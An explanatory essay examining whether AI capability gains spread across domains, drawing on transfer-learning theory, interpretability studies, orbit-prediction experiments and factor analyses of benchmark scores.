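# Do gains in AI capability spread across all domains? The evidence on transfer between tasks

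## What it means for AI gains to spread across domains

Developers usually train an AI system to improve at something specific, such as writing computer code or avoiding arithmetic errors. How far the benefit extends beyond that target is an open question. A system that becomes better at mathematics might also become better at law and at steering a robot arm, or it might improve only at mathematics. Here, a *domain* is a family of tasks that draw on similar knowledge and skills, such as mathematics, coding or law. A *totalising gain* is an advance that raises performance in all or nearly all domains, including those its developers did not target.

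AlphaGo, a program that the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the standard example of a narrow system. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that training tunes. Policy networks picked out promising moves, value networks judged how good a position was, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The networks learned from games between human experts and then from games that the program played against itself. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, beat the European champion 5–0, and in 2016 defeated the world champion Lee Sae Dol in Seoul. But its networks could only take in a Go position and give out a move or a judgement of the position, so AlphaGo could not play noughts and crosses or read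 a sentence.

In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that a later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. DeepMind used the same training method for all three games, but AlphaZero started learning each one knowing only the rules, so its skill at Go did not help it at chess.

GPT-6 Astra is a language model (a neural network that takes in and produces text, and often images) that OpenAI released in 2026. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, uses the same model to help them draft complex legal documents, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into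 stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey's *How Lawyers Are Using AI to Draft Contracts Faster* (2026) says that drafting contracts with language models has become routine in modern law firms, though Harvey has a commercial interest in making that claim.

Models from Anthropic, another large developer, have a similar range. Anthropic reported that a general-purpose Claude model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. It produced 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof in 30 hours and helped engineers finish software migrations they could not otherwise have attempted.

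### Level, breadth, transfer and rate

AlphaGo and Astra differ in several ways, and arguments about spreading gains often go wrong by confusing four things. *Level of capability* is how well a system performs in a given domain. AlphaGo's level at Go, for example, was superhuman. *Breadth* is the range of domains in which a system performs well, whatever the cause. *Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It is negative when performance falls, and researchers call it *far transfer* when the two tasks look very different, like chess and arithmetic. *Rate of improvement* is how quickly performance in each domain improves from one model to the next.

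Most of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can sit the same test. Its score gives a model's level on those tasks, and people usually take it as a sign of the model's level in the wider domain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with its predecessor on fourteen benchmarks, including these five:

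| Kind of work | Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Robotics in simulation | RoboDojo Sim | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Office knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Reading charts | Chartography | 44.8% | 73.4% |

Each figure is a level, and a column of respectable figures gives a rough idea of how broad a model's abilities are. The difference between the columns, divided by the time between the two releases, gives a rate of improvement. Which domain improved faster depends on how the gain is measured. Coding rose by 16.7 percentage points and computer use by only 5.8, but Fable 5.1 had few points left to gain on the computer-use test. Fable 5.2 gained about 35% of the points its predecessor had missed on that test, against about 25% in coding, so computer use improved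 faster by that measure.

The table does not measure transfer. The robotics score may have risen because Anthropic worked on robotics or as a by-product of other work, and the two columns would look the same either way. A large rise in a single domain is also ambiguous. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and within months Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. These scores do not show how much of the improvement came from training on mathematics.

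A model can also be broadly capable without being equally good at everything. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, reports that the model scored about 85% on a test of coding through a computer's command line, 55% on a test of legal research, and 7% on a test of completing whole pieces of legal work. (Older Claude models did the tasks that Fable's safety filters blocked.) The tests differ in difficulty and in how strictly they are marked, so the gaps between scores are only a rough guide to gaps in skill. Still, the model's performance clearly varies even within law.

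An AI system can become broad through transfer between skills or through a great deal of separate training. Developers could train a system in 1,000 skills, each on its own data, with improvement in one having no effect on the other 999. Someone who tested it only on those skills could not distinguish it from a system whose skills all came from a single source. The difference would appear on a task outside the list, where the system has nothing to draw on, and in the developers' expenses, since they paid to train each skill separately. A second system might have only 100 skills, each of which helps a little with tasks just outside its training. It starts out narrower, but may end up broader if it can use each newly reached task to reach the next. Experiments would have to show whether such chains hold for more than a step or two.

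Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, offer a definition of generality that leaves the cause out on purpose. Let *f*(*t*) be a model's performance on task *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *Q* be a probability distribution over tasks, which fixes how much each task counts. The model's generality is then its expected performance:

generality = E[*f*(*t*)], for tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

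The formula has no term for why a model does well, so the system with 1,000 unconnected skills can score as high as any other. It has two weaknesses as a measure of breadth. The first is that the score depends on the choice of *Q*. If *Q* contains only Go, AlphaGo is close to perfectly general. The second is that very different models can have the same average. A model that is perfect in half of all domains and useless in the rest scores 0.5, and so does a model that is middling everywhere. Dhar and colleagues point out a version of this problem, in which one model may fail on the easiest tasks and another with the same average on the hardest. They therefore also measure how success is spread over levels of difficulty.

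### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim that AI gains spread across domains is that performance improves in every domain together, from a single cause. The weak form is that performance improves in most domains, but by different amounts.

In principle, one well-measured domain that stayed flat while the others improved would refute the strong claim. So would proof that the domains improved for unrelated reasons. That second possibility makes the strong claim harder to support with a product launch. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and each may have helped some domains more than others.

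The weak claim is only that capability rises across domains, whatever the cause. Scores rose on all fourteen benchmarks in Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and the gains reported in percentages ranged from under 5 points to more than 37. This is what we would expect if the weak claim were true, though Anthropic chose which benchmarks to publish. But the weak claim could be true with or without transfer between domains. People with good evidence for it sometimes reason as though they had established the strong claim, for instance by expecting progress in a domain that no developer has worked on.

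### How a language model gets its abilities

To tell whether a gain spread beyond the domains that developers targeted, one has to know which domains those were. The way developers build language models makes this hard to determine.

The first stage is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. The model is given part of a document and predicts what comes next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The documents include contracts, proofs, recipes and computer programs, and a model that predicts all of them well has learned something about each. OpenAI uses public internet data, data from partner organisations, and material from users and human trainers, according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

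*Supervised fine-tuning* comes later and trains the model to imitate worked answers, such as a good reply to a question or the code that fixes a bug. The data sets are much smaller than in pretraining, and somebody has to write or select the examples, so this stage usually has a recognisable purpose.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, which makes similar answers more likely in future. The method is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program. AlphaGo also learned through imitation and reinforcement, with a reward for winning, but all its examples and rewards came from Go.

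Pretraining makes it hard to say which domains a developer has not targeted. A developer who never tried to improve a model's knowledge of tax law has probably still trained it on many documents about tax law. If the next model answers tax questions better, the cause might be transfer from other domains or more effective learning from those documents. Transfer is easier to study in the later stages of training, because a researcher can train a model on mathematics alone and then measure how its performance changes in other domains.

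### Two accounts of why scores rise together

When one model overtakes another, it tends to do so on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one statistical dimension captures about half of the variation in scores, and describes two worlds that would produce this pattern, one "deep" and the other "contingent".

In the deep world, which I'll call the *shared-ability account*, one underlying ability drives scores in many domains. Developers can only improve that one ability, and doing so raises scores in all of those domains. In the contingent world, or the *separate-investment account*, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve each ability.

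Notation from Dhar and colleagues puts the two accounts on one scale. Suppose that a model's performance on each task *t* is *f*(*t*) = *g*ₜ(*I*), where *I* is a short list of hidden quantities and the function *g*ₜ describes how the task draws on them. In the pure shared-ability account, *I* is a single number, and performance on every task increases with it. In the separate-investment account, *I* has one entry for each domain, and each domain draws only on its own entry. Many possibilities lie between these, such as a dozen hidden abilities that each serve several domains. Dhar and colleagues consider the hidden quantity unnecessary for evaluating models. They picture an engineer who tries to give a robot a general "athletic intelligence" for handball, badminton and polo, and who fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example assumes this incompatibility, though, and whether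 mathematics and law conflict in the same way is an empirical question.

The accounts lead to different predictions when a developer works on only one domain. Suppose a company trains its model only on mathematics, and its mathematics scores rise. On the shared-ability account, the underlying ability must have improved, so scores in law and coding rise too, by amounts that depend on how much each domain draws on that ability. On the separate-investment account, scores in law and coding stay the same until someone invests in those domains.

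Large developers almost never train a model in one domain and then test it in others, because they work on everything at once. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores look roughly the same whether gains spread across domains or come from separate investment in each. The nearest commercial case is a company that cares about a single domain. Harvey took Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, and trained it further on legal work. On tasks from Harvey's own benchmark that were held back from training, the share on which the model met every requirement rose by 9 percentage points. The model also improved substantially on legal benchmarks from two other companies, so it had learned more than the quirks of one test. But all of these benchmarks cover legal work, and a supporter of the separate-investment account could reply that legal drafting is a single ability. Mathematics or chemistry scores from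 before and after the training would have been much stronger evidence on whether gains spread across domains.

Examples from history support both sides. Epoch AI counts AlphaGo as a time when AI looked contingent, and the early language models as a time when it looked deep, because training on loosely filtered web text was enough to beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Current practice is also mixed, since OpenAI sells both a general model and a version set up for lawyers. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports that the legal version ranked first in a test covering 24 areas of law. The existence of this version suggests that general progress doesn't deliver everything lawyers need, although such versions can consist of tools and instructions as well as extra training.

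### What depends on the answer

What forecasters need to track depends on how gains spread. If one ability drives everything, then money spent where training is easiest, as in mathematics and code, also improves performance in medicine and management, and a single trend line is a fair guide to them all. A model might also gain abilities that nobody planned or thought to test. If developers pay for each ability separately, forecasters have to follow budgets and data domain by domain. Progress could still be broad and fast, and Epoch AI expects it to be for as long as growth and investment continue. But it expects little help from transfer, so a fall in spending would slow progress, and a domain that nobody funds would stay behind.

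Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Theory and studies of the inside of neural networks can explain how learning one task might help with another, but they rarely give the size of the effect in a working model. Comparing scores across many models shows which domains rise together, but not why. A controlled experiment, in which researchers train a model on one domain and test it on others, can establish cause, though usually only for a small model and a handful of domains. Reports of abilities that appeared without targeted training are reliable only if the reporter knows what the training data contained, and outsiders seldom do. Measurements of uneven performance can refute the strong claim with one solid counterexample, while the weak claim is much harder to refute because it already allows gains to differ in size between domains.

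## Why learning one task might help with another

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search a finite set of options for the best one, such as the shortest delivery route. Each problem gives every option a score, such as the length of a route. The program examines options one at a time and uses the scores it has seen so far to choose where to look next. They proved that all such programs perform equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores. A program that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search on others. At first sight, this seems to rule out AI gains across all domains.

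The year before, Wolpert had proved a similar theorem about learning from examples. Suppose a program must sort ten objects into two classes and has been given the correct class of nine. Two ways of sorting all ten fit this information, one for each class the tenth object might belong to. If every possible way of sorting the objects counts equally, any guess about the tenth is right half the time, whatever method the program uses.

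These theorems are compatible with a totalising gain, which only has to cover the domains that people actually work in. The theorems average performance over every mathematically possible function, and nearly all of those functions are noise that nobody would want to predict. A method could therefore do well in every domain people work in, as long as it does worse on problems that never come up.

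Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that neural networks are such a method. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. For a million coin flips, there is usually no program much shorter than the list of results. Almost all possible data are patternless in this way. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real collections of images and tables, most of the label sets shrank to well below their original size.

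Neural networks also tend towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues measured how likely GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was to produce number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

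In one experiment, researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel per column. They then trained a network designed for photographs to classify the pictures. Such networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but this one classified the pictures well even though their neighbouring pixels were unrelated to each other.

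Real problems are a special selection, but that alone doesn't show that a given program will do well on them, as Wolpert (2020) had already pointed out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. How well a program does depends on how closely it matches the problems it is given, and any given program would do badly on many special selections, so anyone who expects it to do well has to argue for the match. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method did best on data held back from training. Without assumptions about the problems, there is no formal reason to prefer it to choosing whichever method did worst. Goldblum and colleagues think that the theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models, but their experiments are evidence for the kind of match Wolpert asks for, at least on the data sets they tried.

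Still, this evidence is about one method working in many domains. Goldblum and colleagues trained the photograph network from scratch on each table, just as AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go separately. Transfer requires two tasks to share something more specific that a model can learn from one and reuse in the other.

### How much related tasks can save

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) worked out how much such reuse could save. A program that recognises handwritten letters has to ignore small tilts and shifts, whichever letter it is looking for. If it learns to do this for A, it doesn't have to learn it again for B.

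In Baxter's model, a learner faces *n* related tasks. It learns one set of features for all of them, where a feature is a quantity computed from the input, such as the amount of curvature in a pen stroke. Each task then adds a small rule of its own that combines the features into an answer. Baxter showed that the number of examples required for each task grows in proportion to

*a* + *b*/*n*

Here *a* reflects the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and *b* measures how complex the set of possible features is. The examples needed to find the features can be spread across the tasks, but each task still needs its own examples for the learner to find its rule.

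Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 1,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because the formula leaves out constant factors. A task learned alone needs 1,010 examples. Ten tasks learned together need 110 each, and a hundred tasks need 20 each. The hundred tasks therefore need 2,000 examples in total, while learning them separately would require 101,000. However many tasks are added, each still needs at least 10 examples.

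The shared-ability and separate-investment accounts can be read as a disagreement about the sizes of *a* and *b*. If most of the difficulty of law, mathematics and medicine lies in features that all three share, a model that has learned two of them needs few additional examples to learn the third. If most of it lies in what is particular to each, the model needs nearly as many examples as one starting from scratch. Baxter's theorem is compatible with both accounts because it allows anything from no saving to a number of examples per task that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

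Baxter also proved that features learned from enough tasks will probably work for new tasks of the same kind. In one experiment, he and a colleague trained a measure of similarity between images on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 characters it had not been trained on.

This second result applies only when the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, so success with Japanese characters doesn't guarantee success with speech. It also limits only the average error. If the learned features allow an average error of 0.05 across tasks, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 0.5 or more. And the theorem doesn't ensure that good shared features exist. If none of the available features suit all of the tasks, the error stays high however many examples the learner sees.

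The number of different tasks matters separately from the amount of data. A million examples from each of five tasks would reveal almost everything about those five and very little about a sixth. Dhar and colleagues, who base their case for measuring generality partly on this theory, conclude that with *n* tasks and *m* examples of each, the uncertainty about performance across all tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). This can't be right in general, because it treats extra examples of the same tasks as being as useful as extra tasks. An earlier step of their derivation includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, but they drop it from the final formula without justification. A developer who wants to know whether a model will cope with unfamiliar work therefore needs more kinds of task rather than more data on the old kinds.

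### A limit on the error in a new domain

Baxter's learner has examples of every task it trains on. In practice, people often train a system in one domain and then use it in another where they have few worked examples or none. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users' e-mail that must work for a new user, whose e-mail is different. They call the domain with the training examples the source and the new one the target.

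Their theory applies to rules that sort things into two classes, such as spam and not spam. For any rule in the set that the learner can choose from,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the rule is wrong in the domain where it was trained. The *divergence* measures how different the inputs in the two domains are, as far as the learner's set of rules can detect. Any two rules in the set disagree with each other on some fraction of inputs in the source and some fraction in the target, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the set can achieve.

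The proof takes three steps. Call the trained rule *h* and the best joint rule *h*\*. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of *h*\* plus the rate of disagreement. That rate can exceed the rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence, which follows from the definition. And in the source, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two source errors added together. Adding these up gives the bound. (Anyone who estimates the divergence from a sample has to add a further term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

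Suppose the spam filter has a source error of 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10, and λ is 0.02. The filter's error for the new user is then at most

0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17

If λ is 0.40 because the new user has very different ideas about what counts as spam, the limit rises to 0.55, which is useless, since tossing a coin would give an error of 0.50. By definition, λ is also the lowest total of source and target error that any rule in the set can achieve, so a filter with a source error of 0.05 must have a target error of at least 0.35. More training on the source can't help, because it would only make the filter better at applying a standard the new user doesn't share.

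The bound of 0.17 is a ceiling, so the true error could be far lower. It also doesn't show that the source training helped, because a filter without that training might have done just as well. A low divergence alone doesn't make the bound low. Two people might receive identical e-mail but disagree about whether newsletters are spam, which would make the divergence zero and λ large. A researcher can estimate the divergence without labelled examples from the target, by testing how well a program can tell the two domains apart, but estimating λ requires knowing the right answers in both domains.

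For far transfer, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. A large network can easily distinguish a contract from a mathematical proof, so it could follow one rule for contracts and another for proofs. Two such rules could agree on every proof and disagree on every contract, which makes the divergence 2, its largest possible value. Half of that is 1, so the bound allows the network to be wrong on every contract. Learning mathematics may still help with law, but this theory can't establish whether it does.

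A few labelled examples from the target domain help. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors in the source and target domains. When they tested this on judging whether a piece of writing is positive or negative, a well-chosen weighting beat training on the source alone, the target alone, or both with every example weighted equally.

### Features that serve many contexts

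In all these theories, transfer depends on whether tasks share structure and whether the learner picks it up. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, can look for signs of both.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability team used a technique called circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. They built a substitute network that imitates the original, but whose internal activity separates into features a person can often recognise, such as one that becomes active for the idea of smallness. Then they traced which features influenced which others as the model arrived at an answer.

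In one experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active each time. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and separate features for the language of the question determined which word came out. The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a word meaning "small" in the language of each question. This is better evidence than similar activity alone, because it shows that the model was using the shared features to produce its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that sharing increases with scale, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

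Addition gave a similar result. The model had features that became active when it added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that favoured answers ending in 5. They were also active in text without a plus sign, for example when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume from the volume's number and the year the journal began.

Languages are a favourable case for transfer, though, because people write about the same things in English, French and Chinese. A model that has to predict text in all three gains a great deal from representing the subject matter once. Mathematics and law have much less in common. The journal example is closer to the evidence a supporter of the shared-ability account needs, since it links arithmetic with reading references, but the skill that transfers is adding two numbers.

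### Narrow rules for arithmetic

Other researchers found that a single skill can be less unified than these results might suggest. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do sums by a general procedure, like the one children learn at school, or by remembering answers. They located the parts of several models responsible for arithmetic and examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network.

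The researchers found a limited number of neurons that each followed a narrow rule of thumb, rather than a general procedure or a store of memorised sums. A neuron might become active when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, for example, and then make certain answers more likely. One neuron made answers such as 5, 05 and 005 more likely, and the researchers classified it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6. No single rule gives the right answer to a sum, but many of them together favour the right answer more than any other. This combination, which the researchers called a "bag of heuristics", accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

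If a model has no general procedure for addition, it's hard to see how learning addition could teach it a general ability to reason. But these models were much weaker than current ones and had to answer immediately. Today's models usually write out intermediate steps, which lets them follow a procedure even if each step relies on rules of thumb.

The findings about addition also conflict less than they seem to, because a model can apply a narrow mechanism in many contexts. The features that Anthropic found for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 resemble entries in a lookup table more than a general method of addition, yet the model used them in very different kinds of text. Transfer between tasks depends mostly on how widely the model applies a mechanism.

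### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict where a planet would be. Newton later found the laws that produce the ellipses, and those laws also applied to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

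Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict the next positions of the planets. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a related task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The masses, positions and velocities that determine a planet's path also determine the force, so a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed very few examples. After further training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the forces at the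 remaining points poorly.

They repeated the test on 10,000 simulated solar systems, with the network predicting the size of the force, and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁. As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the answers from the most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

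A broader test had a similar result. Vafa and colleagues retrained copies of the network on 100 small data sets, where the right answers were always simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The retrained networks often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states. In a small additional experiment, three general language models from 2025 also did badly at filling in missing forces, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and each model saw only ten known values per solar system.

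This result is a serious problem for the idea that good prediction automatically produces understanding that a model can use elsewhere. But the network was compared with an ideal predictor that knew the true state of each system, so some transfer may still have occurred. Comparing it with a network not trained on orbits would help show whether learning them had helped at all.

Vafa and colleagues made that comparison with Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white tiles on a 64-square grid. They trained networks on records of games, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. Again, the networks seemed to lack a full model of what they were predicting. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got squares wrong. But the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched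 those on the real one, so the network had kept enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal.

But learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) judged which colour had more tiles on the board with 95.6% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not. When it judged whether black had more tiles in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on three such tasks, and earlier training on moves improved accuracy every time. Types that seemed to rely more on the true state of the board also tended to benefit more, although five types are too few to establish a pattern. So partial and untidy knowledge can transfer, at least to tasks about the same board.

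### Getting from Kepler to Newton

The orbit experiment left open whether such networks are unable to learn Newton's laws or whether something in the training had prevented it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a few design choices largely determined whether the networks learned the laws.

One problem was how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The network had to learn from the data that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal map of space was badly distorted, so it could hardly work out distances or forces. They switched to ordinary continuous coordinates and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up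 into large ones.

The new networks predicted orbits accurately but did not learn Newton's account of gravity. Liu and colleagues examined what a network represented when given a planet's last 100 positions. They used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity and scores 1 if its estimates are perfect. The probes scored about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse, but only about 0.9 for the gravitational force. The network was in effect using Kepler's approach, fitting a curve to past positions and extending it.

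Liu and colleagues then gave a network only the last two positions, which are too few to trace an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's laws. The probes' scores reversed, to about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

The network hadn't done this before because training rewarded accurate predictions, and Kepler's approach was the better way to get them. Networks that saw 100 positions made more accurate predictions because fitting a long curve is less sensitive to noise. The data contained the structure that orbits share with other problems in physics, but training didn't reward the network for using it. Developers of language models likewise can't assume that a model has learned the most widely useful account of a subject just because it has learned to predict text about it.

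The evidence that the network learned Newton's laws is more limited than it may appear. All the simulated suns in this study pulled with the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. Liu and colleagues also only speculate that a network that represents Newton's laws internally would handle unfamiliar situations better. Reading the force from a network's internal activity doesn't show whether the network would learn a new problem faster.

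### From shared features to shared skills

Vafa and colleagues point out a more general weakness of probes. A probe may be able to read several descriptions of the same situation from one network, but it can't show which of them the network uses. Interventions like Anthropic's do show this, but only for the prompts the researchers examine.

Even a feature that a model uses in two domains may contribute little to transfer. For example, a negation feature might be active both when a model checks a proof and when it drafts a contract. Further training on proofs might improve the model's ability to plan a long argument but leave the negation feature unchanged, in which case its contracts would get no better. To link shared features to transfer, researchers also have to change the training and measure the skills, as Huan and colleagues did in 2025 when they compared models' internal activity before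 and after further training on mathematics.

Accounts of what happens inside large models are also very incomplete. Anthropic's team reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those prompts were a sentence or two long. A model drafting a contract can write thousands of words, with a separate computation for each one.

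## What correlated test scores across models show

Researchers can also study how widely gains spread by comparing the scores of many models on many tests. If the models that do best in mathematics also tend to do best in coding and law, something must connect those abilities. It could be transfer, but there are several other possible explanations.

### Measuring how far tests agree

Suppose that five models take three tests and get these percentages:

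| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 40 |

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models, and *d* standing for the difference between a model's places on the two tests,

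rank correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

From worst to best, the models rank A, B, C, D, E on the mathematics test and B, A, D, C, E on the coding test. Four models' ranks differ by one place between the tests, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Mathematics and law also correlate at 0.8, and coding and law at 0.7.

*Principal component analysis* measures how much of the variation among models a single number per model can capture. It rescales the tests so that scores on each are equally spread out, then adds up each model's scores using the weights that capture the most variation. In this example the weights are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, so this sum, called the first component, is close to a plain average. It accounts for 84% of the variance, the usual measure of variation. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, here 10% of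 the total. In this example it is the difference between coding and law scores, which separates C and E (relatively good at coding) from D (relatively good at law).

*Factor analysis* is similar, but it assumes that each test score combines the effects of hidden factors that several tests share with effects specific to that test, such as those of badly written questions. A single factor can reproduce all three correlations in the table, and it accounts for 77% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for more because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

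The number of tests matters too. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component holds a share of

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With many tests, the first component's share of the variance is close to the average correlation, *r*, so a large share mostly reflects a high average correlation. With few tests, the share is large even if the tests are unrelated. It is 25% for four unrelated tests, and chance raises it further when there are only a few models. Researchers therefore often use *parallel analysis*, which keeps only the components that are larger than the corresponding ones in random data with the same number of models and tests.

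When one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores among models, it is known as a *general capability factor*.

### How strong the general factor is

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

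A principal component analysis led Epoch AI to describe the deep and contingent worlds. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and the main ones were similar in size, so it was again close to an average. The second component was much weaker, and parallel analysis put it on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks, but relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest models on this component were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

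Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the separate-investment account. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and had not done similar work on advanced mathematics, where its models were unexceptional. But Claude Fable 5 later scored high on the same tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic may have started investing in mathematics, or general progress may have improved its models' mathematics too.

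Other studies disagree about how many dimensions the scores have. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in models from the GPT-3 era, which it interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor was enough, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single component was. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) concluded that two numbers per model determine most of its scores.

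| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component, 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133, mostly incomplete | Components of the complete parts | Two components, over 90% |

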